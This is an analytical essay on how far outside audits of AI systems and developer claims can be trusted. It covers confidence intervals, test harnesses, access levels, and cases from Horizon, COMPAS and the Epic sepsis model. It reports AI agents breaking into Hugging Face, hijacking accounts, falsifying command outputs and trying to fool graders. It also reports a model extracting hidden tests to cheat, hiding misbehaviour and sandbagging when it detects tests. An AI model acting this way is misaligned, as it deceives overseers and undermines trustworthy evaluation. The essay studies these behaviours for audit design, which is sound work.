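Careless methods don't seem to explain the gap. The reviewers found no difference between the two groups on the usual checks, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments and followed them up. Sponsored studies were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment, but their conclusions matched their own results less often. Lundh and colleagues infer that sponsorship introduces a bias the standard checks miss. For example, a company might compare its drug with a weak rival and do everything else properly. The developer in the invented dispute could do the same by sending its safeguard 10,000 easy requests and counting the failures correctly.

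This doesn't show that any particular sponsored study is wrong. Companies may mainly fund trials of products they have good reason to think will work, in which case many of the favourable results will be true. The review also compared studies with each other, not with a known right answer. It supports discounting a developer's favourable result somewhat, but not assuming it is wrong.

Newer figures show the same pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92% of 303 trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product, against 80% of 106 trials with both industry and other funding. Because both groups had industry funding, the comparison doesn't show how fully independent trials turn out.

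Well-known disputes between outsiders and developers are useful for seeing what evidence settled the argument, but we can't use them to estimate an error rate for AI audits. People remember these disputes because someone suffered or a company was embarrassed, and few people write about an audit that matched the developer's figures.

### The Post Office and Horizon

In 1999 the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system developed by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed that money was missing, the Post Office demanded it from the subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015 courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon, most after prosecutions by the Post Office. Although the Post Office was Fujitsu's customer, it defended the system as if it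 had developed it.

Under pressure from members of Parliament, the Post Office hired a small firm of forensic accountants, Second Sight, in 2012. In its interim report in July 2013, the firm described defects that had affected 76 branches, but said it had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems with the Horizon software. The Post Office emphasized the second statement. As the accountants looked at more cases, they became more critical of Horizon and of how the Post Office investigated shortfalls. They also complained that the Post Office was withholding documents they needed. The Post Office ended their engagement in 2015 and rejected their conclusions.

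More than 500 subpostmasters then sued. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled in the High Court that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls in branch accounts and had done so many times. He found that the version in use until about 2010 was not remotely robust. Its successor was better but still had significant bugs, and the version introduced in 2017 was much more robust. He also found that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster knowing, which the Post Office had long denied. The judgment did not show that Horizon had caused every shortfall. But in 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, and in 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute.

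Second Sight's doubts therefore held up, but the case does not support deferring to every sentence an auditor writes. If the law had presumed the 2013 report to be true, the Post Office could have relied on its sentence about system-wide problems, and the subpostmasters would have had to disprove it. That sentence was accurate about what the firm had found so far, but it was little guide to what was in Fujitsu's files. The trial succeeded where the audit had stalled because the court made the Post Office disclose far more, and two opposing experts could argue about what the evidence meant. The best evidence against the system came from the internal records of known errors kept by Fujitsu, which had built it.

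### Presuming that the computer works

A change in English law had made the subpostmasters' position harder. Under a 1984 statute, prosecutors could use a computer record only if they could show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, thought this rule impractical, and Parliament repealed it in 1999. Courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was in working order unless there was evidence that it wasn't.

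This is a Thayer presumption, which a little contrary evidence removes, but a subpostmaster facing an unexplained shortfall could rarely produce even that. She could say she hadn't taken the money, but the error logs that might have explained the discrepancy belonged to Fujitsu, and she couldn't get at them.

There were sensible reasons for abandoning the 1984 rule. Almost every prosecution now involves some computer record, and few defendants dispute that their bank's computers calculate correctly. If prosecutors had to prove that every system was reliable, they would spend a lot of effort on points nobody contests. A narrower rule could require a system's owner to disclose its known faults once someone gives a reason to doubt the system. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on whether and how to change the presumption in criminal cases.

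### A sepsis alarm with two accuracy scores

Sometimes an outsider and a developer get different numbers because they asked slightly different questions. Epic, a company that sells electronic health record software, supplied hundreds of hospitals with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 stays at their hospital.

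Wong and colleagues measured how often Epic's sepsis model gave a higher risk score to a patient who went on to develop sepsis than to one who did not. Random guessing would get 0.5 on this measure, and a perfect model would get 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. At the alert level they examined, the model flagged 18% of all patients and still missed 67% of those with sepsis.

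Epic objected that hospitals were supposed to tune the model to their own patients, but the Michigan team's figures suggested another explanation. When the team also counted scores from the first three hours after sepsis began, the result rose from 0.63 to 0.80, within Epic's range. By then doctors may have noticed the illness and started ordering tests and antibiotics, and the model can pick up on those orders. A 2024 Michigan study found the same pattern. The model scored 0.87 on data from the whole hospital stay, but only 0.53 on data from before doctors had ordered a blood culture, a common test for sepsis.

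So both sides could have calculated their figures correctly. But a doctor needs the warning before she diagnoses sepsis herself, and the outside figure of 0.63 was the better guide to whether the model provided that. Epic overhauled the model in 2022, adopting a more widely used definition of sepsis and advising hospitals to train it on their own data first, so the 0.63 doesn't describe the revised version.

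The outside figure also didn't prove the original model useless. In a randomised trial at a Cleveland hospital, published in 2022, emergency patients whose doctors and pharmacists saw Epic's sepsis alerts got antibiotics after about 2.3 hours, compared with 3 hours for other patients. A weak predictor may still help if it prompts busy staff to look again. If a contract had promised hospitals a score of at least 0.76, the Michigan result would have been strong evidence of a breach, but showing that the model had never benefited anyone would have required different evidence.

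### Two correct calculations about COMPAS

COMPAS is a program that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with what they did over the next two years, and reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Northpointe, the developer, denied this, and both sides could cite figures from ProPublica's data to support their claims.

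| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those who did not reoffend, share that COMPAS had rated medium or high risk | 45% | 23% |
| Of those rated medium or high risk, share that did reoffend | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to have received a high-risk score. Northpointe relied on a different finding, that a high-risk score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

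Mathematicians soon showed that no program could generally meet both sides' standards. Suppose two groges each contain 1,000 people, and 500 reoffend in the first group and 400 in the second. A program flags 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend. In the first group it correctly flags 300 people and wrongly flags 200, which is 40% of the 500 who did not reoffend. In the second it correctly flags 240 and wrongly flags 160, which is only 27% of the 600 who did not reoffend. The program meets Northpointe's standard but fails ProPublica's because the groups reoffend at different rates. To equalize the rates of wrong flags, the developer would have to give up something else, such as catching the same share of reoffenders in each group.

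A court that presumed ProPublica's findings to be true could accept the false positive rates of 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants without deciding that COMPAS was unfair. Northpointe had little reason to dispute those figures. The two sides disagreed about which figures mattered, and a court couldn't settle that by deferring to ProPublica on the facts.

ProPublica had also made a factual mistake. Three years later, in 2019, the economist Matias Barenstein found that the reporters had kept some reoffenders in their data whom they could not follow for a full two years, but had dropped similar people who had not reoffended. This raised the apparent reoffending rate from about 36% to 45%. Correcting the mistake changed the second row of the table more than the first, so ProPublica's main comparison still held. Barenstein could find the mistake because ProPublica had published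 its data and code.

### Crash tests at the wrong speed

An outside tester can also be wrong, even one with an excellent reputation and no money from the industry. The American magazine *Consumer Reports* accepts no advertising and buys the products it tests. In January 2007 it reported that most of 12 infant car seats had performed badly in crash tests, some disastrously. It said the tests, run by an outside laboratory, simulated a frontal crash at 35 miles per hour and a side impact at 38. The finding was alarming because the seats were sold nationwide and met the federal safety standard. Manufacturers disputed it.

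The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal agency that regulates car safety, reviewed the laboratory's methods and concluded that the side-impact tests had reproduced the forces of a collision at more than 70 miles per hour. When the agency tested the seats in conditions closer to the 38 miles per hour the magazine had intended, they stayed attached to their bases. *Consumer Reports* withdrew the article about two weeks after publishing it and brought in outside experts to find out what had gone wrong.

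The usual warnings about auditors would not have helped anyone catch this mistake, because the magazine had no client to please and had truthfully recorded what happened to the seats. The test conditions were wrong, and readers could not check them. A manufacturer's own successful tests would not have exposed the mistake either, since they could show only that the two sides disagreed. To find it, someone had to examine the laboratory's set-up and repeat the test at the right speed.

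The speed of the correction also matters, because parents who believed the article might have stopped trusting seats that protected their children. A regulator bound to accept the magazine's finding might have ordered a recall before discovering the error. Under a rebuttable presumption, the manufacturers would probably have won eventually, if they could get the laboratory's records.

The error affected the side-impact tests, so it did not prove that every seat was as good as its maker claimed. A public agency settled the matter, not the manufacturers' word. The agency had its own test facilities and no stake in either side's figures.

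### Two reports on the Hugging Face break-in

The most detailed recent comparison concerns an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was putting through a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

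The three investigators took no payment but accepted free computing worth about $400,000 from OpenAI. Over three visits totalling six days, they studied more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an improvised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. They could question OpenAI's researchers, but they could not run the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July.

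| Subject | OpenAI's report | Wijk and colleagues' report |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | May to late July, including training and the company's response | Mostly 7 to 13 July |
| Models responsible | Mainly an unreleased research model, with some activity by GPT-5.6 Sol | About 95% the research model and 5% GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Why agents attacked Hugging Face | To find solutions to the test | Mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked |
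| Tampering with records | No observed attempt changed the logs that graders or monitors see | About 7% of transcripts contain some falsified results |
| Tasks the agents could not do | No model had solved 22% of them | The test's creators thought 30–40% impossible |

The two reports agree that impossible or nearly impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat, and that the agents mostly tried to fool automated graders rather than people. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears, because OpenAI used the outside investigation in writing its own report, and Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

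The outside account of the agents' motive is more convincing for the days it covers. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of meeting on the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. They had little need to steal answers after that. But they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts to check how they had got the answer, and their reasoning shows them looking for ways to get past that check. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

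OpenAI's explanation may still fit other moments. Its report describes an agent searching Hugging Face for a missing file during training in May. It also says that on 8 July, the day agents set up the message board, they asked for test material hosted on Hugging Face. The several hundred agents may not all have had the same motive, and Wijk and colleagues say only that curiosity about the scorer seemed to be the main one. On that evidence, a court could reasonably find that the agents broke in to help themselves cheat, but it would have less reason to accept OpenAI's narrower statement that they were looking for solutions.

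The disagreement over tampering is harder to resolve. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent had faked a command's output. All the examples they found were small, obvious tests. OpenAI may mean that its logging system faithfully recorded what it received, even when the output was fake, or that its graders and monitors use some other record. If it means that the graders and monitors would have seen the true results, the outside findings are strong evidence against it, because Wijk and colleagues thought a grader would probably have used transcripts like the ones they had. OpenAI could settle this by producing what its monitors recorded for a few of the 96.

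The figures for difficult tasks are also hard to reconcile, even allowing for their different measurements. Impossible tasks should go unsolved, so the unsolved share should be at least as large as the impossible share, but OpenAI's unsolved share of 22% is smaller than the test creators' estimate of the impossible share. Either the creators overestimated, or models sometimes reached a "correct" answer by a route that the task did not allow. OpenAI's 22% is therefore the share of tasks without a correct answer, which may differ from the share that are impossible.

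Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had not published the instructions it gave the agents. In the outside report, Wijk and colleagues did not reproduce them in full, but reported that the instructions clearly told agents to use only the intended method and warned them that they would fail otherwise.

### Errors that OpenAI helped to correct

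OpenAI's staff and data helped correct some of what Wijk and colleagues first got wrong. After the second visit, the investigators worried that their first set of about 285 transcripts left out most of the attack. They searched the set for the agent that wrote each of 15 messages about the attack and found it for only 3. OpenAI searched the same transcripts more thoroughly and found it for 6. It then repeated the search with about 300 messages and concluded that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

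The investigators had undercounted, but they were right that most of the evidence was missing. OpenAI then gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had, chosen by a simple search that they could check. They needed this larger set to discover that agents had falsified some of the records. They also learned that a word they had taken for a stage in the agents' project was the name of one of the agents. A developer that disputes an auditor's count can thus improve the audit by providing better data.

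Other mistakes may remain. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. They reported that it overlooked data, invented differences between datasets and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was describing. According to *How good are slop vestigators*, Greenblatt has called the work a "slop-vestigation". That paper tested how well AI models investigate such incidents, and the best models recovered at most 51% of the known findings. OpenAI's models were also less likely than others to suggest that a group of agents had come from inside an AI company, even when the testers altered the data to point to Anthropic. An auditor that uses the developer's own model to read the evidence should at least repeat part of the work with a different one.

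OpenAI also had the right to remove non-public information from the outside report. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they noted it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They stand by their findings, but acknowledge that concern about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. This kind of dependence can distort audits even when nobody pays a fee. A reader commenting on the version posted on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation on such restrictive terms. The reader wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board.

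In September, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher with no special access, said he had found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and used them to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers from 13 May. Infobae's *El incidente de agentes de OpenAI contra Hugging Face* (2026) relates his claim, drawing on reporting by Reuters. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May incident. Its August report describes an agent using one exposed Hugging Face credential that day to look for a file, which is less than Wiedermann-Moeller says he found. Wijk and colleagues were in no position to notice the difference, because the period OpenAI had set for them began six weeks later.

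## What can an audit of an AI system establish?

The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in could count the agents' messages fairly confidently but had to infer the agents' motives. Most AI audits include both claims that are easy to check and claims that are hard to check. The table lists them from easiest to hardest.

| Claim | Example | What would settle it | What may still be wrong |
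|---|---|---|---|
| A document exists | The developer had a written testing policy on 3 March | The document and a reliable date | Staff may have ignored it |
| A test took place | The developer tested version 4.2 before release | Logs, transcripts and the staff who ran it | The test may have been cut short |
| A tested behaviour occurred at a certain rate | The safeguard let through 10 of 500 requests | Transcripts and a definition of failure | Other requests might give a different rate |
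| The model has an ability, or lacks it | The model can break into a hospital's network | A repeatable success proves the ability | Failed attempts do not prove the lack of it |
| The model will behave in a certain way in use | The safeguard will fail on 2% of harmful requests next year | Only records of actual use | Users, settings and versions change |

A court needs statistics to judge a failure rate, and any claim about future use is a prediction.

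The claims also go out of date at different speeds. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) rates findings about a company's governance as the longest-lasting, because companies seldom change who may approve a release. It rates findings about a model as short-lived, because people keep inventing ways around the model's safeguards. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, but they suggest a trade-off for anyone relying on audits, since the findings that are easiest to check and last longest reveal the least about whether the chatbot will help an intruder.

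### How precise is a failure rate?

In the invented dispute, the developer counted 20 failures in 10,000 requests and the auditor counted 10 in 500. Either count would probably have differed slightly with another batch of similar requests. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 samples out of 100. The interval is about 0.13% to 0.31% for the developer's result and about 1.1% to 3.6% for the auditor's. The auditor's interval is wider because it comes from far fewer requests.

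These ranges are far apart. If the safeguard's failure rate on the auditor's requests were 0.2%, the auditor would expect to see about one failure. The chance of seeing ten or more would be roughly one in ten million, so something other than luck must explain the gap.

The method used to calculate the interval matters for small tests. The usual textbook formula, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), would put the auditor's interval at about 0.8% to 3.2%, which is too low at both ends. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested this formula on 80,000 simulated datasets whose true values they knew. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. When a test finds no failures, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the result were certain. Bowyer and colleagues accept the formula for tests with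 thousands of questions, but for smaller ones they recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which produced the figures above.

### Why two correct counts can differ

A confidence interval allows only for the luck of the draw. It doesn't allow for differences in what the two sides tested.

Suppose the safeguard fails on 0.1% of blunt requests and 2.1% of disguised ones. If 5% of the developer's requests are disguised, the developer will find a failure rate of about 0.2%. If 95% of the auditor's requests are disguised, the auditor will find a rate of about 2%. Each figure predicts the failure rate in use only if real users disguise their requests as often as that tester did. If a third of the harmful requests in use were disguised, the safeguard would fail on about 0.8% of them.

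The number of attempts can matter just as much. If each attempt has an independent 0.2% chance of getting through, a tester who tries every request ten times and counts it as a success if any attempt gets through will report a success rate of about 2%. That may be a fair measure of the risk from a determined intruder, who would also try more than once.

The definition of failure matters too. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compared three definitions, using 9,000 replies per model to 90 prompts. The narrowest counted only harmful replies, the next added any reply that did not refuse, and the broadest also added gibberish. The study also varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. Three of the four models gave broadly stable results, but GPT-OSS 20B failed noticeably less often at higher temperatures.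 An auditor who tested that model at a different temperature from the developer's could get a different failure rate from the same prompts.

Such choices have large effects once many people use a model, because the expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of requests. If the chatbot receives a million harmful requests a year, a rate of 0.2% means 2,000 failures and a rate of 2% means 20,000. The accuracy of these estimates depends on how closely the test matches actual use.

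Related requests can make a test look larger than it is, a problem that is easier to overlook. An auditor might write 50 basic requests and reword each one ten times to reach 500. If the safeguard treats all ten versions of a request alike, the auditor has in effect run only 50 tests, and all 10 failures could come from a single request. One failure in 50 gives an interval of about 0.4% to 10.5%, which is much weaker evidence against the developer than 10 in 500. A standard statistical correction exists for grouped questions, but Bowyer and colleagues found that it also gave unreliable intervals when the test was small.

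### What does a clean result leave open?

Suppose another auditor sends the chatbot 300 unrelated requests and the safeguard blocks them all. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of blocking all 300 would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero.

A quick way to find this limit is to divide three by the number of clean trials. Ruling out a failure rate of 0.2% takes about 1,500 clean trials, and ruling out one failure in 100,000 takes about 300,000. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces this well-established mathematics to work from 1934 and 1983.

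Developers often put several safeguards in front of a model, but multiplying their failure rates can understate the risk, because a clever disguise might fool all of them at once. Suppose the chatbot has two filters, and a harmful request gets through only if both miss it. In separate tests, each filter has blocked all 300 requests it was sent, which suggests that it misses at most about 1%. If the filters failed independently, no more than about one request in 10,000 would get past both. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* gives a formula that doesn't assume independence, and it puts the limit at about 0.5%, or one in 200. The auditor could have established the same limit by sending 600 requests to the whole system without a failure.

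How strong a clean result is as evidence depends on the failure rates the two sides claim. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures this with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a result is under two rival claims. Her main example uses 520 harmful prompts, the size of a public test set called AdvBench. If one side claims a failure rate of 1% and the other 0.5%, a clean result is about 14 times as probable under the lower rate. If the rival rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it is only about 1.3 times as probable, which gives a decision-maker little reason to change their mind.

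Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, concludes that tests of ordinary size are adequate for common failures but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Anyone can check her arithmetic, though the exact ratios depend on her choice to compare each failure rate with half that rate. The two rates in the invented dispute differ by a factor of ten, so a clean result would be much more informative there. If the new auditor drew 300 requests from the same pool as the first auditor, a clean result would be about 235 times as probable if the true rate were 0.2% as it would be if the rate were 2%.

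Even a long round of testing without failures may miss a new type of failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes a way to limit the chance that the next request will reveal one. The tester draws requests at random, recalculates an upper limit on that chance as results come in, and stops only when the limit falls below an agreed threshold. The idea is that if 10 failures came from 10 different tricks, there are probably many more to find, but if one trick caused all 10, there may be few others. The method assumes that the test requests come from the same source as later ones, so it gives less protection against an attacker who reads about the safeguard and invents a new trick.

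### Proving that a model can or cannot do something

A model that breaks into a copy of a hospital's network twice has the ability to do so. An auditor still has to rule out false successes, which can happen if, for example, someone left the password in the test files or a grader misread the result. According to Kaur, the value of a reported success depends on how often the procedure would report one by mistake. If it did so 5% of the time for a model without the ability, a reported success would be up to 20 times as probable for a model with it.

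A failed attempt has many more possible explanations than a successful one. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may have written poor prompts, given it the wrong tools or stopped too early. Elicitation is the effort to bring out what a model can do through prompts, tools or further training. A finding that a model "cannot" break into networks therefore depends partly on the testers' skill at elicitation. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a common error that reviewers find in developers' safety reasoning is treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence.

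Better elicitation makes finding no harmful behavior more informative. Kaur imagines a testing campaign that would get harmful results from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If such a campaign finds nothing, that result is nine times as probable for a safe model as for a dangerous one. An ordinary test set would need about 4,400 prompts, with no failures, to give equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. But if the campaign got harmful results from 85% of safe models instead of 10%, finding nothing would be only 1.5 times as probable for a safe model. An auditor should therefore try its methods on models known to have the ability being tested, and on others known to lack it, before drawing conclusions from finding nothing.

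Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and Kaur notes that they can deliberately underperform on tests they detect.

### One model, two test harnesses

A test harness is the software that sets a model's tools, memory and number of attempts during a test. It can change a result as much as the choice of model. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model must work out without instructions.

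The Standard harness, with which the model scored 62.7%, gives every company's model the same simple interface and leaves the model to decide which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The two headline scores came from different settings for how much the model reasons, but that explains little of the gap. At the maximum setting, the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter harness.

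OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped older moves when the record grew too long. Changing those two settings raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI obviously preferred the higher score, but it gave a reason that can be checked, which is that its products use the same settings.

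Both harnesses are reasonable for different purposes. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models under equal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to show how well a model performs with its maker's own features. It now reports both results, clearly labelled. A customer buying Astra with those features would learn more from the Provider Adapter result, though a buyer comparing suppliers would have reason to start with the Standard one.

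Comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead people even when every number is correct. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that many people had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its own coverage. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which was still a large improvement over Sol.

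Developers have a strong reason to correct an outside test that understates a model's abilities. They have less reason when the test measures dangerous abilities, because a lower score makes the model look safer. An auditor testing whether a chatbot can break into networks should ask which harness the developer uses in its products, and whether an intruder could build a better one.

### Three answers from one set of runs

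Even when everyone agrees on the model, the tasks and the harness, someone has to decide what counts as success. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it used early submissions to find information about hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways.

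| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the second interval is so wide. Counting the cheating as success gave a figure well beyond the range that METR trusts its tasks to measure.

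A court that presumed METR's finding to be true would have to choose one of the three, and so choose a rule about cheating. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the question is whether the model can do a programmer's job as instructed. But if the question is whether it can get past obstacles that someone put in its way, cheating is a worrying success. For either question, METR's transcripts are better evidence than a single number of hours.

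METR's prompts may also have affected the amount of cheating, since METR thinks the wording of task instructions and harness prompts can influence how often a model cheats. A developer could rerun the tasks with clearer instructions and get a different result without either party being dishonest.

### Which system did the auditor test?

An audit result applies to a particular version of a model in a particular setup. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer can change a model's behaviour without changing the model itself, by adjusting a filter, adding a search tool or changing which users reach which model. If an auditor tested a trial version of the chatbot in March, the count may be correct for that version but wrong for the one the hospital's intruder used in May.

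Developers also run many systems at once, including research models and versions for particular customers. An audit of the best-known product can miss a riskier version that engineers use inside the company. Brundage and colleagues warn against treating a favourable finding about one product as a description of the whole company, though they don't regard the finding itself as false. Likewise, if the auditor found a weak safeguard in an internal version, the public version might have a stronger one.

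### Levels of access

Cen and Alur distinguish four things a developer might let an auditor examine. The training data can reveal privacy problems, and the training procedure can reveal questionable choices about what the developer rewarded. The model's design before training shows how its parts fit together. But none of these three reliably shows how the fourth, the finished model, behaves. Cen and Alur therefore recommend that auditors at least be able to send the finished model requests and read its replies (black-box access).

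Black-box access is enough to count 10 failures in 500. It doesn't reveal the developer's intentions or procedures, and without other information an auditor may not know what to ask. Deeper access answers different questions about the invented dispute:

- With the safeguard switched off, the auditor could see whether the model is able to give an intruder useful help at all.
- Logs of real conversations would show how often people disguise harmful requests, and so whether 0.2% or 2% is closer to the rate in use.
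- Access to the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, would let the auditor train the model further and look for abilities that ordinary prompts do not bring out.
- Interviews with staff could reveal that the developer had dropped a test because the results were bad.

The four levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues propose, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs), combine access, time and method.

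| Level | Time and access | A conclusion it could support | What the auditor might miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks; requests to several versions, with filters on or off, and some internal information | We found no evidence in three weeks that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
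| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's workings, samples of logs, safety documents and staff | We reproduced the developer's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden systems; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years of continuing oversight; weights, detailed logs and power to examine anything | No undisclosed training run exceeded the agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
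| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks, secure records, hardware tests and unannounced inspections | The developer kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts at evasion | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

An AAL-1 audit could produce the 2% figure, but it probably couldn't explain why the developer got 0.2%. To explain the difference, the auditor would need to rerun some of the developer's tests, which is an AAL-2 method. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and that the higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. A small company that sells a chatbot to one city might reasonably get less scrutiny than a leading developer.

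The levels mainly describe how far an auditor has to trust the developer, so a high level doesn't guarantee a good measurement. An auditor with the weights, the logs and free access to the building could still build a test from 50 poor requests, each reworded ten times. Even a one-day test with only black-box access can prove beyond much doubt that a safeguard fails, if the transcripts show it failing.

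### When the developer chooses the evidence

Suppose a safeguard has a true failure rate of 1%, and the developer tests it in ten batches of 100 requests. About a third of batches that size will contain no failures by chance, so the developer has roughly a three-in-four chance of getting at least three clean batches. If it gives the auditor only those three, the auditor will see no failures in 300 requests and calculate, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 1%. The auditor's arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't support that conclusion because the batches were not a random sample.

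An auditor who finds no failures in records the developer chose can properly report only that those records contained none. Such a finding also adds little to the developer's own evidence. If the developer claims a 0.2% failure rate and the auditor confirms it by rereading transcripts the developer chose, a court has in effect heard the same evidence twice.

A developer can be selective without being dishonest. It may hand over its tidiest records because they are easiest to explain, much as OpenAI's first set of transcripts for the Hugging Face investigation left out most of the attack. The documents may also describe what was supposed to happen rather than what did. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that documentation describes the intended design and gives a limited view of how a system performs under stress.

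METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how a careful auditor can depend on a developer's data. METR's own measurements were too uncertain to establish how capable the model was, so it relied on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. From these it concluded that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models on software and research tasks. METR disclosed this reliance, so readers can treat the conclusion as partly OpenAI's evidence. The conclusion may well be right, but it needs to be challenged differently from one based on METR's own measurements.

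METR also considered incidents, reported by OpenAI, in which the model misbehaved and hid it. METR found the reports partly reassuring, since OpenAI had caught the behaviour and shared it. But if a later model appeared to misbehave less, METR would not know from testing before release whether it had improved or had learned to avoid detection. METR thinks finding out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

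Auditors can reduce the problem by choosing the sample themselves. They could ask for a complete list of the developer's tests, including abandoned ones, pick some at random and rerun them. They would still miss any test the developer left off the list, so they should compare the list with another record, such as the bills for computing time. If the developer refuses any of this, the audit report should say so.

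### What would let someone else check the audit?

*Consumer Reports* corrected its car-seat article within weeks because a government agency could examine the laboratory's methods and repeat the tests. An AI auditor can make this possible by recording:

- the exact version of the model, its filters and other settings, and the dates of the tests;
- the harness, the temperature and the number of attempts on each request;
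- how the auditor wrote or chose the requests, and which ones are variations of each other;
- the definition of failure, who or what did the grading, and how often the graders disagreed;
- every result, including abandoned runs and any suspected cheating;
- who selected the records, and what the developer withheld or removed;
- the confidence interval and the method used to calculate it.

Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors register their questions, measures and criteria for success before seeing any results, which helps guard against the bias that affects even honest graders. They want auditors to specify the conditions under which each finding holds, so that the finding lapses when the developer makes a material change.

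A second auditor who sends the same 500 requests may not get exactly the same result, because models can respond differently to the same request. The Frontier Model Forum describes this variation as unavoidable. But if the first auditor found 10 failures and the second found none, the difference would need an explanation, perhaps that the developer had repaired the safeguard between the two audits.

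Publishing all the requests and replies would help real attackers, and it would let the developer train its model to refuse those 500 requests without making it much safer. The auditor could give the developer the transcripts, which it needs to answer the finding, and use new requests from the same pool for any later test. An independent reviewer could hold the complete set, and the public report could describe how the auditor built it and include a few harmless examples.

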